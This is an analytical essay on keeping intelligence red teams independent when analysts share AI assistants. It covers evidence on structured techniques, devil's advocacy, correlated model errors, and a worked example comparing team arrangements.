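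Welton Chang, Elissabeth Berdini, David Mandel and Philip Tetlock made a broader case against structured techniques in a 2018 paper, arguing that agencies treat biases as if they ran in only one direction. Trainers warn analysts against overconfidence, for instance, but an analyst who is already too cautious will become more so if she heeds the warning. Canadian intelligence forecasts have tended to be underconfident. According to the University of Texas at Austin, which gave Chang and Berdini a student prize for the work, they questioned whether the techniques improve analysis when agencies cannot reliably detect such overcorrection.

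If a whole office takes the same course, overcorrection becomes a shared error. A reviewer who has learned to distrust bold conclusions will find nothing wrong with a draft that is too cautious.

Chang and colleagues also complained that the techniques add noise, or random variation in judgement. ACH breaks one large judgement into dozens of small ones about whether evidence is "consistent" with a hypothesis, but it doesn't define the word. One analyst may take it to mean that the evidence would be likely if the hypothesis were true, and another that the hypothesis is likely given the evidence. Two people who agree about the facts can therefore rank the hypotheses differently. This makes their errors less alike but helps a red team little, because the extra disagreements come from how people filled in the matrix and don't point to anything the original analyst overlooked.

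Artner, Girven and Bruce interviewed managers, analysts and specialists in method in 2014 for *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2017), a study by the research organisation RAND. They found that no agency routinely measured how often its analysts used structured techniques or how the techniques affected quality. Agencies reviewed samples of their finished papers but didn't try to score their accuracy. The few earlier experiments had mixed results. In a pair of experiments from 2000, structured hypothesis testing markedly improved analysts' accuracy in one and had little effect in the other.

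The techniques were also less common than their place in training suggests. Of 29 long CIA assessments from July 2014, 23 showed no sign of them. Most of these 23 gave a consensus view, predicted that current trends would continue, and didn't question the assumptions behind that prediction. The papers that did use the techniques covered a wider range of possible outcomes. One identified four assumptions behind a widely held judgement and set out the evidence for and against each. The wider range of outcomes is the best evidence for the techniques, because a reader who sees several outcomes depends less on an assumption that everyone shares. But Artner and colleagues warn that their sample was too small to generalise from. Analysts also choose when to use a technique, and may choose it for questions on which they already see several possibilities.

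Defenders of structured techniques say that accuracy isn't the only goal. Gustafson, in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, says their main value is making reasoning more transparent and easier to defend, even if they improve accuracy only modestly. A structured assessment leaves a record that others can check and revise as events develop. This is a good argument if the concern is shared sources, because a reviewer who sees the two reports about the 20th in adjacent rows can ask whether they came from the same officer. She could hardly do that from a paragraph saying that "multiple reports" point to a withdrawal.

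But a record helps a reviewer only if it matches the analyst's actual reasoning. Among the British analysts, 9 of the 25 ACH users reached a conclusion that didn't match their own revised matrix. The researchers could check the working of 16 of the other analysts, and all 16 reached conclusions consistent with it. A reviewer of those nine matrices would have been checking arguments that the analysts hadn't followed.

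*Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026), a more recent RAND paper published in May, proposes combining structured techniques with forecasting methods. It recommends putting numbers on uncertainty and writing questions that events can settle, and using both alongside scenario planning and red team analysis. The paper presents this as an addition to existing tradecraft, and no trial supports the proposal. An agency that attached probabilities to its red teams' conclusions could later score them and learn whether a technique had made analysts more accurate and whether their errors had become more alike.

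Some researchers have tried to replace the ACH matrix with formal probability. *Individuals vs. BARD* describes an online system in which groups reason together using Bayesian methods, and reports success on test problems modelled on intelligence work. A Bayesian network is a diagram of how events and evidence depend on one another. It can show that two reports came from the same officer, so that the second adds nothing if it only repeats what he said, but someone still has to know that he was the source of both. Karvetski and colleagues tested a simplified form of Bayes' theorem as an alternative to ACH, and it handled correlated evidence no better.

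### Assigned and authentic dissent

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, tested whether someone assigned to play devil's advocate is as effective as a real dissenter. In experiments she and her colleagues published in 2001, groups with a member who really disagreed produced more and better solutions than groups with an assigned advocate. The real dissenter did better than all three versions of the assigned role that the researchers tried. They also found signs that people who listened to an assigned advocate spent more of their effort thinking of reasons for their original view.

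Artner and colleagues similarly conclude from academic studies that devil's advocacy doesn't necessarily make people re-examine their assumptions, and sometimes makes them more confident in the explanation they already preferred. A team that has answered an advocate's objections may feel that its explanation has passed a test, even if nobody, including the advocate, believed the objections.

Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of experiments was more favourable to devil's advocacy, finding that people who received a devil's advocate's critique generally made better decisions than people who received only an expert's recommendation. The findings are compatible because Schwenk compared an advocate with no challenge, while Nemeth compared one with a sincere opponent. An agency with no dissenters may well gain from appointing an advocate, but it shouldn't expect the advocate to replace an analyst who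 thinks the judgement is wrong.

One reason is that a sincere objection is evidence of error even before anyone hears the argument. Suppose 20 of an agency's 100 judgements are wrong, and a dissenter objects to 40 per cent of the wrong ones and 10 per cent of the right ones. She objects to 16 judgements, 8 of which are wrong, so officials who hear that she objects should raise their estimate of the chance of error from 20 to 50 per cent. An assigned advocate objects to all 100, so only the content of his argument can move their estimate from 20 per cent.

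Officials can't use this difference if they don't know which kind of dissent they are reading. Artner and colleagues came across a CIA paper in which a "Team A" and a "Team B" gave competing views of a country's political future. The paper didn't make clear whether analysts disagreed or had argued two sides as an exercise. If they disagreed, readers would also have wanted to know how many analysts held each view and whether the two sides worked on different kinds of evidence.

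The source of an objection also affects error correlation. An assigned advocate usually starts from the same evidence as the analysts who wrote the assessment and has a few days to find fault with it. The State Department's analysts in 2002 disagreed about Iraq because they had weighed the evidence differently over a long period. But an agency can't order people to disagree sincerely, and people who dissent can suffer for it, so officials keep returning to assigned roles, including the permanent office that Israel set up after 1973.

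### When an AI system does the challenging

A language model can fill in an ACH matrix, list the assumptions behind a draft or argue against its conclusion. Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues at Purdue University tested the last use in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024). Groups made decisions using an AI system's recommendations, and some also had a language model as devil's advocate. The researchers varied whether it argued against the recommendation or against the group's majority, and whether people could reply to it. They found some evidence that an advocate that argued against the recommendation helped groups judge when to follow or overrule the AI system. Having an advocate usually didn't make the task feel like much more work.

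This is encouraging for analysts who tend to accept whatever their AI assistant drafts. It doesn't show whether an AI advocate would help a red team, which has to find what the analyst and the assistant both overlooked, because an advocate can make people think harder about a recommendation without adding any evidence.

The main practical argument for AI versions is that analysts often skip the techniques or cut them short. Nearly everyone Artner and colleagues interviewed said that many analysts find them too slow, especially for papers with short deadlines. Even in the experiment with the tribes, where the analysts had a morning or afternoon, 10 of the 25 ACH users didn't check how much their conclusion depended on particular items of evidence. A spreadsheet can do this immediately by deleting each row of the matrix in turn and recalculating the ranking. A language model could also compare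 the wording of hundreds of reports and flag those that seem to come from the same person.

A model can also produce alternative explanations quickly. An analyst with an hour to spare might think of three explanations for a troop movement, while a model could offer thirty and suggest what evidence would distinguish them. Most would be useless, but an analyst can reject a poor hypothesis in seconds, and a single good one that nobody had considered could change the whole assessment. This may be a clear improvement for a small office whose assessments would otherwise go unchallenged.

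Like a human devil's advocate, an AI told to object will object to a correct judgement as readily as to a wrong one. Its fluency may make this worse by making weak objections sound strong. The earlier forecasting tests showed that a contrarian prompt can make a model's errors less like people's, but with some loss of accuracy.

An agency could instead ask a model for its own judgement without showing it the draft or telling it which side to take. Any disagreement would then depend on the case, as a sincere dissenter's does, and could be informative whether or not the model has beliefs. How informative it was would depend on how often the model and the analyst were wrong on the same cases.

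The greater danger comes from using one template and one model everywhere. Suppose the assistant leaves the field hospitals out of the border matrix but correctly counts the two reports about the 20th as one. The totals become −1 for an exercise, −1 for a threat and −2 for an invasion, so invasion drops from first place to last. If the red team asks the same model for a separate matrix, it will probably get much the same rows, with the hospitals still missing.

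The inconsistency that critics dislike in human analysts has some value here. If an analyst working by hand overlooks a report like the one about the hospitals 20 per cent of the time, and a red team independently does the same, both will miss it in 4 per cent of cases. Now suppose a model overlooks such reports only 10 per cent of the time, but misses the same ones whoever asks. If the analyst and the red team both take their evidence from it, both will miss the report in 10 per cent of cases, two and a half times as often as before, even though each overlooks half as many reports. A second red team working by hand would have cut the 4 per cent to 0.8, whereas one using the same model would leave the figure at 10.

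## How agencies could keep red teams independent of shared AI tools

Most of the evidence here is professional guidance and proposals. The relevant experiments involved doctors, online volunteers or AI models working alone, so they can suggest, but not establish, which measures would help a red team.

### Advice from the CIA's journal

Debora Pfaff, a researcher at the National Intelligence University, discussed the problem in a June 2026 note in the CIA's journal. She argues that generative AI differs from earlier intelligence software because it influences how analysts frame a problem. An assistant may have narrowed the list of explanations before the analyst starts to compare them. Pfaff warns that this could push analysts towards the most common interpretations, contrary to the standards that value dissent and red-teaming. She makes five recommendations:

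1. Mark which parts of a product came from AI, and describe the prompts.
2. Strengthen practices that keep human thinking central, including dissent, devil's advocacy and structured techniques.
3. Use several AI models together with human judgement, so that the tools don't all push analysts towards the same answers.
4. Train analysts to recognise AI's weaknesses, such as bias and overconfidence.
5. Keep audit logs, and review cases in which AI-derived judgements led to mistakes.

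Pfaff reports no trial of these measures, and the structured techniques she recommends have a mixed record. She also claims that language models cannot generate new knowledge, but she cites the models' answers about themselves, which are poor evidence. Her warning about mainstream interpretations doesn't depend on that claim. A bigger weakness is that none of her five recommendations requires a red team to use different tools from those used by the analysts it checks.

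The journal returned to AI and digital tools in September. *AI and Expertise*, by a counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as delegation. Officials can't sit in on a foreign government's discussions, so they rely on an intelligence service to observe events and make sense of them. An analyst who uses an assistant delegates part of that work again, and a red team may delegate the same part to the same assistant.

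In *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson, a senior analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence, argues that platforms which reward fast, readable work gradually make it harder for analysts to understand a subject deeply or hold back from a conclusion. These pressures rarely cause an immediate error, so managers may not notice them. Edmondson wants analysts to make their choice of approach explicit. A red team could do this by deciding at the start of each review whether to use the shared AI assistant, and writing down why.

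### Recording a judgement before opening the tool

To guard against errors that come from the order of reading, an analyst can write down her view, her reasons and the evidence she considers important before she opens the assistant. In the border case, a red team member who had listed the field hospitals would probably have noticed that the assistant's list left them out.

The first judgement stays independent only if someone preserves it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists who had already made their own estimates still moved about halfway towards an AI system's estimates after seeing them. They moved whether or not the AI's estimate was better, and moved further under time pressure. An agency should therefore seal the first judgement and show it to the official alongside the revised one.

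The record would also help investigators work out later whether one person copied another's mistake or both made it separately. They can tell from the two people's first judgements, if the record includes when each person saw the other's view. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026) shows that public conclusions alone aren't always enough.

The same precaution makes sense for an AI reviewer. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 on a classification task with and without an earlier verdict in the prompt. On 219 items, a wrong verdict and its accompanying details reduced the model's accuracy from 76 to 68 per cent. A warning in the prompt offset that loss, but on another set of items the model still corrected fewer errors with the earlier verdict (23 per cent) than without it (30 per cent).

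The main drawback of this independence is that it takes more time. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a European guide for radiologists, cites several studies in which doctors worked faster, and performed only slightly worse, when they saw the software's findings while reading a scan instead of afterwards. Still, breast screening shows that a profession can sustain separate second opinions on a large scale. Typically two radiologists read the images independently and disagreements go to arbitration, according to *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, although programmes differ in how much the readers share.

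Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, examined a stricter separation between people and AI. A person and an AI system each judge a case alone. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides, also without AI advice. The researchers calculated how this method would have performed on ten existing datasets, with more than 41,000 human decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting false headlines. In all ten, it was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by an average of 4.45 percentage points.

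People who saw the AI's advice were often too reluctant to change their answers. When the AI was right and contradicted them, they adopted its answer only 34 per cent of the time. A second person who hadn't seen the advice reached the same answer 71 per cent of the time.

But this procedure did about 12 points worse when the AI was wrong. If the first person shared the AI's mistake, nobody looked at the case again. If the first person was right, the second person agreed with them only 47 per cent of the time, probably because cases that misled the AI were also hard for people. A red team's main job is to catch the mistakes missed in this way, so it should also review judgements that the analyst and the assistant agree on.

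Recording a judgement before consulting the AI assistant will achieve little if analysts treat it as a formality or already know the assistant's answer.

### Giving the red team a different model

A second model could protect against errors that come from training text, raters' preferences or a particular way of reasoning, but only if the two models differ in those respects. Buying from several suppliers, as the CIA plans to do, secures the supply of AI but doesn't guarantee such differences.

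*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which discusses AI systems that write and test software, says that different vendor labels are weak evidence that models fail independently. Vendors train on overlapping public text, sometimes build on the same underlying model and test their products on the same questions. In one experiment it describes, mixing models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the models had failed independently. The gain depended far more on which models the researchers combined than on how they prompted them. The paper also warns that someone could plant false material in the shared training text. This is an ordinary kind of threat for intelligence agencies, because a foreign government might try to mislead every vendor's model at once.

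Choosing a checking tool from a different company can even make its errors more similar to the first tool's. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tested models from two families, Gemma and Qwen. The errors of the Gemma model and the larger Qwen model were more alike than those of the two Qwen models. Replacing the original judge with a second stage of checking improved results by 10 points where the errors of the judge and the second stage were least alike, and by 3 points where they were most alike. This comparison covered only six arrangements, but it supports choosing a checker for how much its errors differ from the first tool's, rather than for which company made it.

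More encouraging results come from Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*. They combined forecasts from five models on 113 yes/no questions about events such as election announcements. The reasoning behind the method is an exact identity:

squared error of the average forecast = average squared error of the forecasts − their variance around the average

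Suppose two models put the probability of an event at 60 and 80 per cent, and the event happens. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. The average forecast, 70 per cent, has a squared error of 0.09. The difference of 0.01 is the variance of the two forecasts. If both models had forecast 70 per cent, using the second would not have reduced the error.

Replacing either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro with the best alternative lowered the score of the best combination of five forecasts by less than 0.1 points, on a scale where constant forecasts of 50 per cent score 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. The two were nearly interchangeable. Replacing Grok 4 lowered the score by about 1.7 points, although it ranked only third on its own, because its forecasts were less like the others'. A smaller model the researchers trained on forecasting questions was the next hardest to replace.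 An agency might therefore gain more from training a model on its own past questions than from buying another leading one.

These gains are small, and Aitchison and colleagues chose the best combination using the same questions they scored it on, which favours combinations that did well on those questions by chance. They give no confidence intervals and treat the ranking of the models as more reliable than the exact figures.

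Adding more models may not improve accuracy either. The 15-model vote that Manrique and colleagues tested did worse than the best single model. An agency should instead choose a pair of models by testing how often they fail together on the agency's own questions. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) offers a score for auditing such pairs. It also finds that diversity is a relation between models, so describing one model alone cannot reveal it, and that current models offer little diversity to use.

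Discussion between AI models may help if the models differ. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), groups of different models forecast slightly better after seeing one another's views when all had the same information, but groups of copies of one model did not. Asking one assistant to play three critics is therefore a poor substitute for using three different critics.

Advice from several models can also make people too confident. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) had 348 online workers make predictions, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, with advice from AI panels. Panels of three helped more than a single adviser, but panels of five helped no more than panels of three. People relied too much on advisers that agreed. One dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement confused people. An agency that shows analysts several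 models' answers should also tell them how often those models have been wrong on the same questions.

### Different documents, or no model

Giving the red team different documents protects against errors in incoming reports, even if both teams use the same model. The red team might start with the original reports instead of the assistant's summary, and read a sample of those the assistant ranked near the bottom. In the border case, this could have revealed the field hospitals.

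The evidence from AI forecasters is mixed on whether separate information helps. According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), giving each AI agent separate evidence prevents herding and leads to more substantive revisions than giving them all the same evidence. But in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, it made little difference whether the models had separate or shared information. The information had not significantly improved their forecasts, so that experiment can't show what happens when one group has a document that matters.

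A red team that reads a separate set of documents may miss a crucial intercepted message and spend a week on an objection that the message answers. The agency could avoid this by having the team record its view based on those documents, then giving it the rest of the file.

A red team could also work with no model at all. This keeps the assistant's errors out of the review itself, although people who have read the same public commentary will still share some of them. Shi and colleagues found that a model's errors resembled another model's more than they resembled people's. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that, in tests of deceptive behaviour, people often caught malicious intentions the AI had missed. But it also describes cases in which an AI warning led people to reconsider behaviour they would have dismissed as harmless, so a team without the tool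 would lose some correct warnings.

Keeping some human-only analysis would also preserve skills and give the agency a baseline for measuring the assistant's influence, but the separation may be hard to maintain. Spiro describes AI as a new form of social influence, because many people can privately consult the same authoritative source. A "human-only" analyst might have consulted the same AI tool before the exercise began, or might be reading commentary that someone else wrote with AI.

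### Marking AI's contribution and tracing claims

Marking AI passages shows a red team where the assistant had influence, though it doesn't remove any errors by itself. Agencies are still working out how to do the marking. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It* reports Ellis as saying that CIA analysts are experimenting with ways to evaluate, validate and cite AI-enabled insights.

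Marks on the text don't show when a report was omitted, or when the analyst accepted the assistant's framing but wrote every sentence herself. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* proposes an auditable log of the hypotheses and source biases that analysts considered, which at present rarely accompanies the finished document. Such a log should also list the reports the assistant retrieved and any explanations it suggested that the analyst rejected. Software could collect most of this automatically, though reading it would take the red team time.

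The red team should get the log only after recording its own view. Otherwise the log will introduce the team to the assistant's hypotheses and could spread the shared errors it was meant to reveal.

Analysts can guard against circular reporting, which made Curveball's claims look well supported, by tracing each important claim to its original source. If an AI assistant can't connect a claim to a document, the analyst should treat the claim as a lead to check, not as confirmation, because the model may have learned it from a thousand articles that all relied on one press briefing.

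Secrecy limits this measure. Agencies often conceal informants' identities even from their own analysts, so two reports from one person can look unrelated. Someone with access to both files could tell the red team that the reports share a source without naming the person. That check is quick for a few critical claims but would be very slow for every sentence.

### Protecting dissent and scoring past judgements

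Authentic dissenters can protect against shared error, whatever its source, if they have different evidence or reason differently. Written dissents also keep disagreement from disappearing as analysts edit a confidently worded AI draft. But requiring analysts to record dissent can't protect them from leaders who punish it. Curlee argues that intelligence staff are learning to stay silent because of firings and revoked security clearances. Under those conditions, a register of named dissenters could do harm. Recording how many analysts disagreed, and why, would preserve much of the information with less risk to them.

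An agency can find shared errors, whatever their cause, by collecting sealed forecasts from people and models on the same questions and scoring them later. It can use the scores to choose which reviewers to pair in future, but not to correct the judgement under review. Pfaff's proposed reviews of AI-related mistakes would be less useful for this purpose, because an agency must also count the successes that relied on the same model. Scoring is also slow, so a vendor may replace the model before the results are ready.

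### A ten-person team and a three-person red team

A simplified example shows how much some of these measures might change. Ten analysts answer 100 yes/no questions and go with the majority, tossing a coin if they split evenly. A three-person red team answers the same questions without seeing their answers, and objects if its own majority differs. The assumptions are:

- The assistant is wrong on 20 questions.
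- Without it, each person is wrong on 25 per cent of the questions it gets right and 45 per cent of those it gets wrong.
- People who see advice that contradicts them adopt it 35 per cent of the time if it is right and 20 per cent if it is wrong.
- Apart from these influences, everyone's errors are independent.

The rates for people are close to those in the data that Berger and colleagues analysed. At these rates, when the assistant is wrong, each analyst who uses it is wrong 56 per cent of the time, because 45 per cent start out wrong and a fifth of the other 55 per cent adopt its mistake. When the assistant is right, the analyst is wrong only about 16 per cent of the time.

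The example assumes that a second model has the same accuracy, and it tries values of 0.6 and 0.9 for φ, the correlation between the two models' errors. The lower value is plausible because *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) found correlations of about 0.38 to 0.65 among five models on calculation problems. A value of 0.9 represents two nearly interchangeable models.

| Arrangement | Team wrong | Both wrong | Red team objects to a correct judgement |
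|---|---|---|---|
| Both use the same assistant | 13.5 | 7.6 | 9.8 |
| Red team uses another model, φ = 0.9 | 13.5 | 7.3 | 10.0 |
| Red team uses another model, φ = 0.6 | 13.5 | 6.1 | 10.7 |
| Red team uses no assistant | 13.5 | 5.6 | 15.4 |
| Only the red team uses the assistant | 11.5 | 4.7 | 12.7 |
| Nobody uses an assistant | 11.5 | 3.8 | 17.2 |

(Figures are expected numbers of questions out of 100.)

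If everyone uses the same assistant, about 12.9 of the team's 13.5 mistakes fall on questions the assistant also got wrong. Ten people can easily outvote individual slips, but not a mistake the assistant has made more common among them. The red team then misses more than half of the team's errors.

A nearly identical second model barely helps. A second model with a φ of 0.6 reduces joint error about three quarters as much as taking the assistant away does, with far fewer mistaken objections. Using several models can therefore be a good idea, but an agency won't know which of these rows applies to it unless it has measured φ.

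Recording judgements before using the shared assistant can also change the result. If the red team seals its answers first, those answers correspond to the row in which it uses no assistant. If it reports only its revised answers, sealing brings no benefit and the result is the same as in the first row. Sealing can help the ten analysts too, because each is more accurate with the assistant but their majority is more accurate without it. A manager might therefore do well to collect their sealed votes and then let only the red team use the tool.

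Source tracing addresses errors that none of these arrangements would remove. Suppose fabricated reports mislead everyone on 5 of the 100 questions, whether or not they use AI. Both teams are then wrong on 12.3 questions if they share the assistant and on 10.3 if the red team doesn't use it. If tracing exposed half of the fabrications and led the red team to the right answers, it would prevent another 2.5 joint errors.

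Recording dissent also helps readers judge how reliable a team's conclusion is. In the shared-assistant arrangement, a team that splits nine to one is wrong about 2 per cent of the time, while one that splits six to four is wrong about 42 per cent of the time. Readers can't see this difference if the report gives only what "the team judges" and omits the split.

Real colleagues share sources and persuade one another, so the example makes large groups look more reliable than they are. It also covers only answers, not the quality of the arguments, but a red team may expose an important omission even when its own answer is wrong.

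### When to let the red team use the assistant

Supporters of faster adoption can fairly object that weakening a red team is a serious drawback of keeping it independent. SCSP's *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), written with an Australian think tank, argues that people who collate evidence by hand are more likely to miss an important item, and that an AI model can hold far more material at once. It also suggests that analytic review, which has much "human redundancy", could become more efficient. Reducing that redundancy is reasonable if three editors are checking the same citations, but it is a mistake if the third reviewer catches errors the other two share.

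Speed also matters, because a warning that arrives after an invasion has no value. Ratcliffe told an audience in June that the CIA couldn't "afford to wait for a risk-free approach" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*). In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, former CIA analyst Schlickenmaier warns that agencies risk becoming obsolete if they don't change. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), published in the CIA's journal, proposes collecting, analysing and disseminating intelligence at the same time. Such a system would leave little time for a separate first judgement unless its designers built in a pause.

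The objection also has experimental support. Berger and colleagues found that AI advice improved accuracy at every level of human skill they examined, though separate judgements were more accurate still. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people worked with an AI system that was right 75 per cent of the time. When they overrode it, they were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. Overriding it at random would have introduced three errors for each one corrected, so they were not much better than chance at spotting its mistakes. A red team that objects to a good tool's conclusions may have the same trouble.

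AI advice doesn't always make people's errors more alike. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, a majority vote among people without AI raised accuracy from 67.8 to 70.5 per cent, about a third of the gain that independent errors would have given. Among people who had AI help during the task, a majority vote raised accuracy from 75.5 to 82.6 per cent, about three quarters of the gain that independent errors would have given. The AI probably corrected mistakes that people tended to share. It could do the same for analysts who all expect a government to repeat its past behaviour, provided the model isn't biased towards the same prediction.

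In the worked example, a red team without the shared assistant catches about two more of the analysts' errors per 100 questions but raises between five and six more mistaken objections. As a rough rule, removing the assistant is worthwhile if missing an error is more than about three times as bad as investigating a mistaken objection. That is plainly true for a surprise attack, but probably not for a routine forecast of next month's grain exports.

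The case for letting red teams share an AI assistant is stronger when the assistant is more accurate. If it were wrong on only 5 questions in 100 and the other assumptions stayed the same, taking it away would add about 17 mistaken objections for each extra error caught. Officials who heard that many would soon stop listening. Supporters of shared tools therefore have a good argument when a model has a strong record on similar questions and mistakes are easy to reverse. The case for separation is stronger when the question is new, the adversary is trying to deceive, or the team has relied on the assistant to select its evidence.

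A red team can often form an independent judgement and still use AI. If it has a day, it can spend the morning reading original reports without AI, seal its judgement, and use a different model in the afternoon to look for what it missed. If it has only an hour, it may be able to spare just one person to read the reports while the others use the assistant.
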